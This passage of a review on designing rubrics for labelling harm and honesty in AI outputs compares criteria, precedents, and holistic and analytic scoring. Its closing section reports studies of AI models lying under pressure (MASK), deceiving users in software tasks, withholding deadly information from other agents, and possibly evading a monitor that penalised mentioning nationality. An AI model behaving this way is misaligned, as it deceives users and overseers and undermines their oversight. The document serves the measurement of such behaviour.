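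The large advantage of precedents therefore disappeared when the correct answers came from written definitions. This supports the suspicion about Case Law Grounding but doesn't settle it. The models were newer and may interpret rules better. They also used the past decisions as examples, with no binding vote, so their answers could differ from those decisions. The past decisions were also an imperfect guide to the definitions, since the researchers' annotators judged only 83.7% of the posts flagged by Bluesky's service to be unsafe.

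Models also flagged far too many posts when the written policy gave only short label definitions. Adding each label's scope and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate and raised F1 by up to 25%. In the will example, this would mean listing what counts as pressure and stating that an honest request does not.

### Why similar cases helped in one test and hurt in another

Majumdar and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the past decisions: ten random posts per label, the ten most typical of each label, and the ten most similar to the post under review. The last method is the closest to precedent, and it did much worse than using typical posts. Models began to flag harmless posts, often as "rude".

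This probably happened because the similar posts retrieved for the model were all ones that Bluesky's service had flagged, and the only safe examples were ten posts from a separate collection of organisational accounts. A model checking a harmless joke would have received several similar jokes labelled as violations, but its safe examples would have been posts from newspapers and universities rather than acceptable jokes.

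A later experiment on most of the same posts fits this explanation. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, that return a choice or a probability instead of written text. They replaced images with written descriptions and, for each post, retrieved the five most similar posts as precedents, with the benchmark's own safe or unsafe labels. Adding these precedents raised Jev's AUC, the chance that a model scores a random unsafe post above a random safe one, from 0.893 to 0.936, and Laya's from 0.521 to 0.661. Similar cases helped when they could be either safe or unsafe. But they came from the same source as the correct answers, so this test has the same built-in advantage as Case Law Grounding.

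Mazzoni and Failla also found that adding precedents to written rules can greatly improve accuracy, though the gain varies by model. They asked models to name the rule that a post broke, or to answer that it broke none, and added five precedents to the full rules without changing the list of possible answers. Jev's accuracy rose from 52.7% to 65.1% on six large Reddit communities, from 48.4% to 53.6% on a test set covering more communities, and from 29.4% to 51.6% on sentences labelled under Facebook's hate speech policy. Laya gained about 9 points on the Facebook task but hardly changed on Reddit, where it lost 1.4 points on one test and gained 1.4 on the other.

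On the Facebook task, the researchers also tried precedents without the rules, and replaced each policy's name with an arbitrary code. Jev scored 52.5%, slightly better than the 50.9% it scored with readable names. It seems to have matched each sentence to similar precedents and copied their code, without using the policy's meaning. This works as long as new sentences resemble the precedents.

High accuracy with precedents alone can also be misleading. On the larger Reddit test set, Jev reached 58.3% with precedents and no rules, compared with 53.6% with both. But half the comments in that test broke no rule, so a model that always answered "no rules broken" would score 50%. With precedents alone, Jev correctly gave that answer for 90% of the acceptable comments, but named the right rule for only 26.5% of the violations. With rules and precedents together, it named the right rule for 43.9%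 of the violations, so a team that cares about catching violations would prefer to use both, despite the lower overall accuracy.

### Changing a policy by relabelling old cases

Precedents are a practical option when a policy changes often. *CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu that labels posts using precedents alone, without written rules. A model summarises each post and keeps its most suspicious phrases word for word. Software then retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000, and each case that is close enough to the post counts as one vote for its label. Each case has its own similarity threshold, which is stricter when the harm is only implied, so that harmless posts on the same subject aren't labelled harmful. If no case is close enough, the system sends the post to a person.

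Moderators change the policy by relabelling the stored cases, without changing the models. Lu and colleagues tested this on 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, 10,000 of which changed label under a revised policy. They report that the system did better than prompted and retrained models both before and after the change. Precision reached 86.8% and recall 90.1% for its best categories.

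Someone who knows the new policy still has to decide the new label for each stored case, so the policy is interpreted when the library is updated rather than when each new case is decided. In the will example, suppose a team decides that sitting in on the solicitor's meeting is harmful after all. If it uses criteria, it can add a sentence, but if it uses precedents, it has to find every stored case whose label depended on a relative's presence and check whether that label should change. If it misses half of them, new decisions will be based on a mix of conflicting labels from the old and new policies.

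### Short examples inside written criteria

Writers of criteria can also put a few examples in brackets after each criterion. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how this affects agreement between people and LLM judges. The benchmark has 101 research questions and 2,593 criteria written by people. Three commercial AI systems answered the questions with long reports, and nine experts and an LLM judge assessed whether each report met each criterion.

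The researchers compared three wordings of the criteria. The first had no examples, the second had short ones, such as the name of a relevant study or policy, and a language model had expanded the third with qualifiers and more examples. They measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels, "met" and "not met".

| AI system that wrote the reports | No examples | Short examples | Expanded by a language model |
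|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

In their summary, Sharma and colleagues say that short examples raised agreement by 3 to 4% and automatic expansion lowered it by 15 to 20%, but the scores in the table differ a little. Short examples raised agreement by 1.2 to 2.8 points, which is 3 to 4% of the starting score for two of the three systems and less than 2% for OpenAI's. Expansion lowered it by 19 to 22 points. When judges could also answer "partially met", short examples raised agreement by 2.5 to 3.6 points and expansion lowered it by 15 to 19 points.

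The gain from short examples is small but appears in every comparison. The loss from expansion is large, and the researchers attribute it to changes in meaning and emphasis. If the original criterion is that a report mentions side effects, and the expanded version is that it "thoroughly discusses common and rare side effects, including their frequency", a judge will fail reports that the experts passed. The paper describes only one set of expert verdicts, so the loss may have occurred mainly because the expanded criteria required something different from what the experts had judged, not because longer criteria are harder to apply. Either way, a team that lets a language model revise its rubric should check the new text against labels it already trusts.

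These criteria concerned the quality of research reports, where an example often just names an acceptable answer. An example of harmful pressure has to represent a much wider range of behaviour, so harm labels may not show the same gain.

### Examples near the boundary

Which examples a rubric includes can matter more than whether it includes any. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) describes a study in which workers on Mechanical Turk labelled pictures by answering questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?" Whether a wolf, a cartoon dog or a robot dog counts depends on what the labels are for. Someone training a car to avoid animals might want wolves included, and an online shop might want toys included.

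The researchers first asked workers to search the internet for pictures whose labels were unclear from the instructions and to tag each with a short description. One worker sent a picture of a chihuahua tagged "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the phrase can also mean a small breed. Another sent a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until they recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. The researchers then labelled some of the unclear pictures and added them to the instructions. Nine new workers labelled the test pictures under each version of the instructions.

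The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, and accuracy on wolves and foxes in the task where the researchers wanted these counted as dogs.

| Guidance added to the question | Average over six tasks | Wolves and foxes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.0% |
| Randomly chosen pictures | 78.1% | 14.8% |
| Ambiguous pictures | 85.8% | 44.4% |
| Written tags for the ambiguous cases | 89.3% | 74.1% |
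| Ambiguous pictures and tags | 88.6% | 48.1% |

An example near the boundary of a category is more useful to annotators than an obvious one, which they would have labelled correctly anyway, because it rules out a reading they were considering. A spaniel marked "yes" fits every reading of "dog", but a robot dog marked "no" rules out the readings that include toys. Workers who saw ambiguous examples such as the robot dog correctly rejected stuffed toys every time, although no example showed one. Workers who saw no examples answered correctly 22% of the time.

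Random examples helped on average, but in the task where wolves counted as dogs, they lowered overall accuracy from 70.1% to 66.4%. If most of the examples show ordinary dogs, people may conclude that only ordinary dogs count. On the ambiguous pictures in that task, most of the nine workers were wrong, so more votes would have made the wrong answer look more certain.

Written tags did better than pictures. A tag such as "inanimate objects", marked "no", is in effect a short criterion that identifies which feature of the picture matters. Someone who sees a picture of a wolf marked "yes" has to guess whether the label covers wolves, wild animals or anything with four legs. Text examples need explanation too. Annotators would learn much less from the hospital example in the will rubric without its explanation that using her dependence counts as pressure.

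The study used only 40 images, and the researchers both chose the clarifying examples and decided the right answers. The test also contained the kinds of ambiguity that the examples addressed. This can't be assumed for a harm rubric, since users will keep producing borderline cases that its writers didn't think of.

### Narrow sets of examples

If all the examples in a rubric look alike, annotators may mistake what they have in common for the rule. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) found signs of this in 14 datasets for testing reading and reasoning. Crowd workers wrote the questions after reading instructions with a handful of examples. On average, 73% of the examples in a dataset's instructions shared one word pattern, and about 60% of the questions workers wrote had the same pattern. In one dataset about how long events last, all the examples began with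 "how long", and so did 88% of the test questions.

The pattern might be the natural way to ask such questions, so the researchers ran a small experiment in which ten people wrote questions from instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the duration questions written with examples and 38% of those written without. In another task, 32% of the questions written with examples asked for a name, compared with 8% of those written without. The pattern was therefore partly natural, but the examples strengthened it considerably.

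The narrowness also affected models trained on the data. Parmar and colleagues trained T5, a language model from 2019 and 2020, only on questions that followed the pattern in the instructions. On new questions, the smaller version's average F1 (out of 100) was 55.9 when the questions followed the pattern and 42.2 when they didn't. A larger version scored 54.5 and 50.0, and this smaller gap shrank further when the training data included both kinds of question. Today's much larger models may be even less sensitive, but a test set with the same narrow pattern would not reveal the problem in a model of any size.

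These workers were writing questions, not assigning labels, so the study doesn't show that annotators copy patterns when they judge text. They might still do so. Both harmful examples in the will rubric involve a brother, so an annotator might come to look for replies that turn the aunt against a rival, and mark as harmless a reply that frightens her about losing her home. A classifier trained on the labels would have few examples of that kind of pressure to learn from.

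Adding more examples doesn't solve this by itself. In five of the 14 datasets, workers used the pattern even more often than it appeared in the instructions, and these datasets had relatively many examples. Parmar and colleagues recommend varied examples, and suggest showing each worker a different random selection from a growing pool. That suits tasks that aim for variety, but it could backfire for prescriptive labels, because annotators who see different examples may form different ideas of the rule. A harm rubric can instead vary the subject, wording and type of pressure within one shared set. It also helps to pair examples that differ in a single respect, such as a letter that gives honest reasons and the same letter with an invented illness.

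### The missing comparison for AI outputs

No published study appears to compare criteria, examples, a combination of the two, and precedents for labelling harm or honesty in AI outputs. The closest comparison of written policy and past decisions, by Majumdar and colleagues, used social media posts. Sharma and colleagues used AI outputs, but judged them for quality and did not test precedents.

In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (2024), 37 people without programming experience each built personal filters for YouTube comments in three ways: by labelling examples, by writing keyword rules and by describing unwanted comments to GPT-4. The descriptions produced the best filters, measured against each person's own labels for 100 comments. But the labelled examples trained a simple statistical classifier and the keyword rules only matched phrases, so GPT-4's greater ability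 could account for much of the difference. The GPT-4 tool also encouraged people to add examples to their descriptions, and many descriptions therefore contained examples too.

An experiment on AI outputs could randomly assign annotators to the four forms and have them all label the same chatbot replies. The correct labels would have to come from people who had not supplied the precedents and who had worked out what the policy requires for each reply. Some replies should involve kinds of harm that none of the examples or stored cases cover, because precedents and examples help least there and annotators have to rely mostly on the wording of the criteria.

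## One overall rating or several separate questions

With a holistic rubric, annotators apply all the criteria at once and give a single overall label or score. With an analytic rubric, they answer a separate question about each criterion. In the will example, annotators using a holistic rubric would judge whether the reply is harmful, while those using an analytic rubric would judge whether it helps the user to deceive the aunt, whether it helps to pressure her, and whether it helps to isolate her.

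Separate answers show what annotators disagree about, which a single label hides. But a classifier usually needs one label per item, so someone has to decide how to combine the answers.

### Three rules for combining answers

Under an "any violation counts" rule, a reply is harmful if it fails on even one question. A weighted sum assigns points to each failure and labels the reply harmful if the total reaches a threshold. Pareto dominance compares two replies instead of labelling each one. It ranks one above the other if that reply is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and otherwise gives no verdict.

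Suppose someone who has taken sleeping pills every night for a year asks a chatbot how to stop. Reply A recommends cutting down slowly with a doctor's help, but mocks the user for getting into this position. Reply B politely recommends stopping all at once, which can be dangerous.

| Question | Points for "yes" | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it recommend something dangerous? | 3 | No | Yes |
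| Does it discourage seeing a doctor? | 2 | No | No |
| Does it mock the user? | 1 | Yes | No |
| Total | | 1 | 3 |

If a total of 2 or more counts as harmful, the same answers lead to three different results.

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Safer reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation counts | Harmful | Harmful | Tie |
| Weighted sum | Safe | Harmful | A |
| Pareto dominance | No label | No label | No verdict |

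The "any violation" rule works well when every criterion is serious enough to fail a reply by itself, but here it gives mockery the same label as dangerous advice. The weighted sum distinguishes the two, but someone has to choose the weights, and small faults can add up. A reply that mocked the user and discouraged a visit to the doctor would score 3, the same as Reply B. With equal weights, as in many rewards built from yes-or-no criteria, A and B would tie. Pareto dominance needs no weights, but it leaves more pairs unranked as the number of criteria grows, because each reply is likely to do better on at least one.

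### A comparison on essays and instruction following

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared holistic and analytic rubrics on two tasks that already had human ratings of both kinds. One task was scoring school essays from three assignments. Trained raters had given each essay an overall score, and a later dataset added scores for criteria such as organisation and word choice.

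The other task was judging how well language models followed 50 instructions, with five responses to each. Three experts gave every response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met the instruction's requirements, such as describing every chapter in a list. Two LLM judges from 2024, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, then rated the essays and responses under both kinds of rubric.

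The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which checks whether two raters put items in the same order. Without ties,

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Suppose a judge and a human each score four essays, which make six pairs. If they order five pairs the same way and one the opposite way, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. A tau of 1 means they order every pair the same way, −1 means they order every pair the opposite way, and 0 means the two cases are equally common. A judge that scored every essay one point below the human would still have a tau of 1, even though none of its scores matched. Huynh and colleagues chose tau because LLM judges often use a narrower or shifted part of the scale. They used a version that adjusts for ties.

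On instruction following, both judges agreed with people most under the holistic rubric.

| Rubric for instruction following | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic, no examples | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Holistic, three examples | 0.585 | 0.578 |
| Analytic, each criterion in a separate call | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Analytic, all criteria together | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Analytic, separate calls with examples | 0.471 | 0.426 |

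The gap between separate and joint judging is large and statistically significant for both models. The gap between 0.536 and 0.464 is harder to interpret because the holistic figure compares the judge with people's overall scores, while the analytic figure compares it with their answers about the criteria. The researchers also did not test this gap for significance.

Ties may also explain part of it. If people answer only "yes" or "no" and the judge gives a finely graded probability, this version of tau can't exceed about 0.71, even when the judge scores every "yes" above every "no". The limit is lower still if most answers are "yes".

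Asking separate questions did better on some of the essays. The table gives GPT-4o's results, with the lowest and highest tau among the four or five criteria for each assignment.

| Essay assignment | Holistic, 10–18 examples | Separate calls | All criteria together | Separate calls with context and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive essay | 0.437 | 0.362–0.497 | 0.388–0.464 | 0.472–0.554 |
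| Answer about a passage, general rubric | 0.695 | 0.627–0.673 | 0.595–0.696 | 0.639–0.698 |
| Answer about a passage, rubric specific to it | 0.629 | 0.524–0.610 | 0.510–0.652 | 0.546–0.676 |

For the persuasive essays, four of the five criteria had a higher tau than the overall score, even without examples. For the other two assignments, the overall score had a higher tau than every criterion judged in a separate call. Adding background on the assignment and three scored essays significantly raised GPT-4o's agreement with people on all 13 criteria. The researchers added both at once, so the examples may not account for the whole increase. The same additions significantly lowered Llama's agreement on three criteria for the persuasive essays and significantly raised it on two for the last assignment.

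Examples hardly helped on the instruction-following criteria. Huynh and colleagues suggest this is because the example responses came with different yes-or-no questions from the ones being judged, whereas the example essays answered the same assignment under the same rubric as the essays being judged. Under the holistic rubric, examples raised tau for both judges, but not significantly.

### Why splitting helped in some cases and not in others

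Huynh and colleagues offer three explanations. One is that an early answer influences the later ones. For example, a judge that gives an essay a low first score may mark it down on everything else. Researchers have studied this "halo effect" in human raters since 1920, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges criteria one at a time by default to avoid it. On instruction following, the judges leaned heavily towards "yes" when they answered all the questions together, and their answers were closer to people's when each question had its own call.

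The essay results support this explanation less clearly. Llama agreed with people significantly more in separate calls on 11 of the 13 criteria. GPT-4o did so on six, but agreed significantly less on four.

Another explanation is that raters using the holistic rubric for the persuasive essays had to weigh many features at once, so splitting it may have made rating easier. This fits GPT-4o's results but not Llama's, since Llama's tau for the overall score on those essays (0.576) was higher than for any single criterion.

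The remaining explanation is the rule for combining answers. For instruction following, the researchers used the share of requirements met, which counts every requirement equally even though some matter more than others. The human ratings suggest this is a real problem. The same experts gave overall scores and yes-or-no answers, but the rankings from the two had a tau of only about 0.54. But the combining rule can't explain the gap between separate and joint judging, because both used the same rule. It also can't explain the essay figures above, which compare scores on one criterion at a time.

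### Separating the annotator's severity from the content

The Measuring Hate Speech project used many questions to build a scale instead of a yes-or-no label. *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory* (Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues, 2020) describes how 11,143 annotators on Mechanical Turk labelled 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They answered ten questions about each one, covering sentiment, respect, insult, humiliation, inferior status, dehumanisation, violence, genocide, whether the comment attacked or defended a group, and whether it was hate speech. Most questions had five ordered answers, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

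The researchers combined the answers with a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing. It estimates how likely an annotator is to choose one answer rather than the next milder one:

log-odds = comment's hatefulness − question's difficulty − annotator's severity − difficulty of that step

A question is difficult if only very hateful comments get a high answer, as with the question about genocide. A more severe annotator gives a high answer only to more hateful comments, and so flags less. Suppose a comment has a hatefulness of 1, and the question and the step between two adjacent answers both have a difficulty of 0. An annotator with severity 0 has log-odds of 1, or a 73% chance, of choosing the more hateful answer. An annotator with severity 2 has log-odds of −1, or a 27% chance. They will often disagree, but the model can account for this by their difference in severity,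 without changing the comment's score.

The model can estimate an annotator's severity only if annotators label some of the same comments, so each person labelled six comments from a shared reference set and 20 others. If someone gives lower answers than most people on the shared comments, the model attributes the difference to that person and adjusts their other answers to account for it.

Kennedy and colleagues don't need annotators to give identical answers, as long as each one applies their own bar consistently, whereas kappa counts every difference between annotators as disagreement. The researchers removed annotators who gave poor-quality answers, and the resulting comment scores had a reliability of 94%.

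Splitting the question barely improved the accuracy of a classifier trained on the data. When a model predicted the separate answers and then converted them into a score, its scores had a correlation of 0.843 with the comments' scores, compared with 0.839 for a model that predicted the score directly. The separate predictions do show which features produced a high score.

The Rasch model assumes that annotators share one scale and differ only in how severely they rate. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, object that this treats real differences of view as statistical error. They reanalysed the 0-to-4 ratings of AI-generated images from *Whose View of Safety?* and compared each demographic group's ratings with the policy-trained raters' labels. East Asian raters separated safe from unsafe images about as well as other groups did. But as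 their ratings rose from 1 to 3, the policy-trained raters did not become steadily more likely to call the image unsafe. A single severity figure can't represent this, because the raters differ in what they mean by each step on the scale.

### The same ten questions given to language models

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) gave the ten hate speech questions to nine language models. All nine had a lower severity than the median human, so they flagged comments more readily overall. Compared with their own general tendency to flag comments, they were even more likely to answer "yes" to the overall hate speech question, but generally less likely to report dehumanisation, violence or genocide.

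One comment described violence against disabled people. About 88% of both humans and models labelled it violent, but 75% of the humans and only 11% of the models labelled it genocidal. The models seem to interpret questions about severe harm literally and the overall question broadly. A team might therefore conclude that the models are too strict if it asked only the overall question, or too lenient if it asked only about genocide.

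The models' high agreement on the violence question (alpha = 0.758) did not reveal that their use of its five answers was disordered, meaning that a higher answer did not consistently require a more violent comment. Kennedy and colleagues had found a similar problem when people answered the genocide question, and reduced it to two answers.

Asking one question at a time made less difference here than in the instruction-following test. Severity changed by less than 0.2 for six of the eight models that Sachdeva and Boudol tested this way. Llama 3.3 70B, the least capable of them, changed the most, becoming much less likely to flag. Stronger models' answers may therefore be less influenced by their previous ones, although a model's average severity can stay the same while its individual answers change.

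Reversing the order of the questions, so that genocide came first, also significantly affected only the four least capable models. For GPT-OSS 120B, the reversal cut the odds of moving up to a more hateful answer by almost half. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend the same analysis for judges of AI outputs but tested it only on comments written by people.

### Two split rubrics for mental health replies

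Two 2026 studies split the judgement of chatbot replies to people in distress into separate questions, with very different results. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) tested a rubric called VERA-MH on 90 simulated conversations. Three clinicians rated each conversation on a 30-item form with five headings, such as whether the chatbot noticed signs of risk and whether it guided the user to human help. The most serious fault under a heading set the rating for that heading, which is a graded form of the "any violation" rule. The clinicians' alpha was 0.77, and an LLM judge's alpha with their consensus was 0.81.

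The newer version described in *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The judge answers the most serious questions first and moves to the next heading as soon as it finds a fault. This shows which behaviour caused a bad rating. Belli and colleagues report that the structure made ratings more consistent, both among clinicians and between clinicians and the LLM judge. They also narrowed the questions as they developed the rubric, which probably helped make the ratings more consistent.

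Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight factors, each with a five-point scale. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes practising and discussing the scales. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the replies. The correlation ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and anything below 0.40 conventionally counts as poor.

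Splitting the question did not produce eight independent judgements. Ratings of the severity and likelihood of potential harm had a correlation of 0.914, so the psychiatrists seem to have based both on one general impression of risk.

Agreement was worst on whether the reply respected the limits of AI. One psychiatrist wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional, and so gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. The rubric's writers could have decided in advance whether replies needed such a reminder, and the psychiatrists would probably have agreed on which replies contained one.

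Correcting for severity would not have fixed these ratings. The average gap between the most lenient and the strictest psychiatrist was 1.69 points on the limits of AI, but between 0.4 and 0.8 on most other factors, so no single adjustment would fit every factor. Also, a rater who gives almost every reply the same score provides little information about which replies are better.

The contrast with VERA-MH suggests that raters agree more easily on narrow questions about specific behaviour than on broad qualities rated from 1 to 5. The comparison is imperfect because the studies used different replies and raters. The VERA-MH clinicians also worked for the company that developed the rubric and received feedback after every 30 conversations.

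### When splitting helps and when it adds error

Splitting an overall rating into separate questions helps most when each question is about something annotators can find in the text and the questions together cover everything that matters. It adds error when the questions are vague or leave out something that matters.

*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) shows how a judgement split into separate checks can miss an omission. LLM judges decided whether a reference answer fully supported each answer to a factual question. Some split the answer into claims and checked each one, others split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered them, and a third group gave a holistic verdict.

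On a test that mixed complete and incomplete answers, GPT-4.1 was right 72.0% of the time with a holistic rubric but only 56.5% of the time when it split each answer into claims. Accuracy fell because a list of an answer's claims doesn't include what the answer left out. Splitting the reference instead raised accuracy to 93.3%. On a test where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, all three methods scored between 96% and 98%.

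The best method also depends on what the label means. Zhang made the incomplete answers by shortening the benchmark's own answers, and labelled them only partly supported. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand, nine of the incomplete ones seemed acceptable because everything in them was true. Under these hand labels, splitting the answer did slightly better than the holistic rubric. For harm, a reply that leaves out an essential warning will pass a checklist of things a chatbot must not say, unless the checklist includes a question about the warning.

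More questions also create more chances for a mistake. If an annotator wrongly answers "yes" to 2% of questions, independently each time, a safe reply has an 18% chance of failing a ten-question rubric under the "any violation" rule. With 30 questions, the chance is 45%. A weighted sum is less sensitive to mistakes, since one wrong answer on a minor question may not push the total past the threshold. Under Pareto dominance, a single wrong answer can prevent a clear verdict.

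*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of students' written answers, found that human raters often agreed more on the overall score than on individual criteria. Only 5 of 31 agreement scores in economics and 32 of 72 in medicine reached a tentatively acceptable level. Higher agreement on the overall scores doesn't make them more valid, though.

A holistic rubric, which asks for one overall rating, may need different wording from an analytic rubric, which scores each criterion separately. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), LLM judges agreed more with people when a holistic rubric included detailed guidelines, but short keywords usually worked better for analytic rubrics. When the judges had to score six criteria at once, the best setup reached an agreement of only 0.321.

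A team can check its rubric by having annotators give each reply in a sample both an overall label and answers to the separate questions. If annotators call a reply harmful after answering "no" to every question, the rubric may be missing a criterion. If they call a reply safe after answering "yes" to a question, that question may be too broad, or the rule for combining answers may give it too much weight.

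## Defining honesty so that it can be labelled

Splitting an honesty rubric into separate questions helps only if its writers have decided what counts as dishonest. They might call a reply dishonest if it is false, if the model believed it was false, if the model was trying to mislead someone, or if it left out something the reader needed. Annotators need different evidence to apply each definition, and the same reply can be honest under one and dishonest under another.

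### One reply under four definitions

Suppose a letting agency's chatbot has one note that a flat flooded last winter and another that an inspector has since found no damp. A prospective tenant asks whether there is any damp, and the chatbot answers, "No, the flat has no damp." In fact, the inspector missed a wet patch behind a wardrobe.

| What counts as dishonest | Label for the reply | Evidence the annotator needs |
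|---|---|---|
| A false statement | Dishonest, because there is damp | The facts about the flat |
| A statement the model believes false | Honest, if the chatbot accepted the inspector's finding | The model's answer to a neutral question about the damp |
| An attempt to create a false belief | Undecided | The model's reasoning text, or its behaviour in altered scenarios |
| A misleading omission | Dishonest, if a tenant needs to know about the flood | What the model knew, and a standard for what readers need |

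Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the chatbot wrote there that the flood would put the tenant off and was best left out, an annotator would have good grounds for calling the reply an attempt to mislead. Without such text, researchers can change the scenario, for example by telling the chatbot that the agency would rather lose a tenant than hide a problem. If the chatbot then mentions the flood, it was probably hiding it before, but if it still doesn't, it may just be answering the question literally.

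False statements are the easiest of the four to label, because annotators only need to know the facts. But these labels measure knowledge more than honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 language models and found that those with larger training runs tended to be more factually accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match). They also tended to be less honest when their statements were compared with their own beliefs (−0.60). A rubric that labels only falsehood would therefore favour a knowledgeable model that lies over a less knowledgeable one that says what it believes.

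Counting omissions can change the results even more. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) designed a game in which four AI agents choose between three rooms with food and one "death room", and only one agent knows which room that is. The researchers called this agent deceptive if it neither shared what it knew nor used it to help the others. By this definition, the informed agents were deceptive in 73% of 392 games. Most of them proposed the death room to another agent, stayed silent, or endorsed a plan that sent someone there. Only one game was categorised under false statements about a room or about the agent's own knowledge.

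When the researchers told all the agents that one of them knew the answer, the number of honest games rose from 79 to 229. The number of games in the false-statement category also rose, from 1 to 42, mostly because informed agents denied knowing the answer when others asked. The same change therefore made the models look much more honest under the broad definition but less honest under a definition limited to false statements.

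A rubric also has to specify whether misleading someone other than the user counts as deception. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models on software work and distinguished "active" from "passive" deception. In active deception, the model recognises that a request is impossible but presents it to the user as achievable. In passive deception, the model helps the user mislead somebody else, for example by writing a report that a failed software release succeeded. Without any added reward or pressure, GPT-5.5 deceived in 2.5% of active tasks and 44.2% of passive ones.

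The two labels also need different evidence. For active deception, annotators look in the model's stated reasoning for signs that it noticed the problem. If it didn't, they label the answer a hallucination or a lack of ability. For passive deception, they need only the request and the answer, because the user has said that the aim is to mislead.

### How MASK compares a statement with a belief

MASK is a set of 1,500 test items, 1,000 of them public, for detecting when a model says something it believes is false. Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that differs from the speaker's belief and that the speaker intends someone to accept as true. They treat a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to deceive.

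Each item concerns one checkable proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The procedure has four steps:

1. Pressure. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to misstate the fact. This might be a request for a press statement on behalf of a client whom the truth would embarrass.
2. Belief. The researchers ask the model about the same fact three times without the pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to see whether its other answers fit.
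3. Translation. An LLM judge reads each response and records which answer it gives to the proposition. A phrase such as "some people say" counts as no clear answer.
4. Comparison. A program compares the pressured answer with the belief. If they differ, it records a lie.

If the model evades the question under pressure, or its neutral answers are inconsistent, the program records this separately, not as a lie. The program also compares the model's belief with the truth to measure accuracy. A model that wrongly believes the poverty rate was below 5%, and writes this in the press statement, is inaccurate but honest.

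Ren and colleagues found that an LLM judge was unreliable when asked to compare the two answers directly, so they used it only to extract each answer, never to decide whether a response is honest.

To check the judge, they did each of its steps by hand on a sample of 150 items. Their labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time, so about 20 items differed. This agreement rate measures how well the judge reads the responses, but not whether the model still believed its neutral answer when it wrote the pressured one.

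The researchers also asked GPT-4o, outside its assigned role, whether it had just lied. Its answers matched the labels in 83.6% of cases, excluding evasive replies. This supports the claim that the model could recognise its statements as false. It is weaker evidence that the model intended to deceive, because a novelist can recognise a character's lie as false without intending to deceive anyone.

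The rule for missing beliefs makes models harder to compare, because a model that knows little has fewer beliefs to contradict. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied on 13.1% of items, compared with 44.5% for GPT-4o, but the small model's answers matched the truth on only 23.0%. When Ren and colleagues excluded items on which a model had no consistent belief, larger models still tended to lie more, but the link was weaker. The link disappeared when they ran each prompt ten times and counted a lie if any response contained one.

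MASK doesn't measure omissions, and it assumes intent instead of testing it. Each prompt is designed to give the model a motive to mislead, and to avoid both obvious fiction and new evidence that might change what the model believes. The main dispute is whether the prompts achieve this.

### Why labels of strategic deception are uncertain

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. They are concerned with models that might hide their aims from their developers. Developers of a detector for such models have to test it on correctly labelled cases, but a contradiction between two of a model's answers can have several causes other than deception.

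Misleading behaviour may be a conditioned response rather than an attempt to change what someone believes. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false, but an opossum plays dead by instinct, and a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may do so without representing what Alice will believe.

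Planned deception and a learned habit look different only when circumstances change. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who plainly doesn't believe it, the whining is probably a habit. Smith and colleagues apply this reasoning to a model that summarised loan applications. Training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised it for mentioning nationality. The model began to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have planned to get past the monitor, or it may have picked up a style that earned rewards. The summaries would read the same either way.

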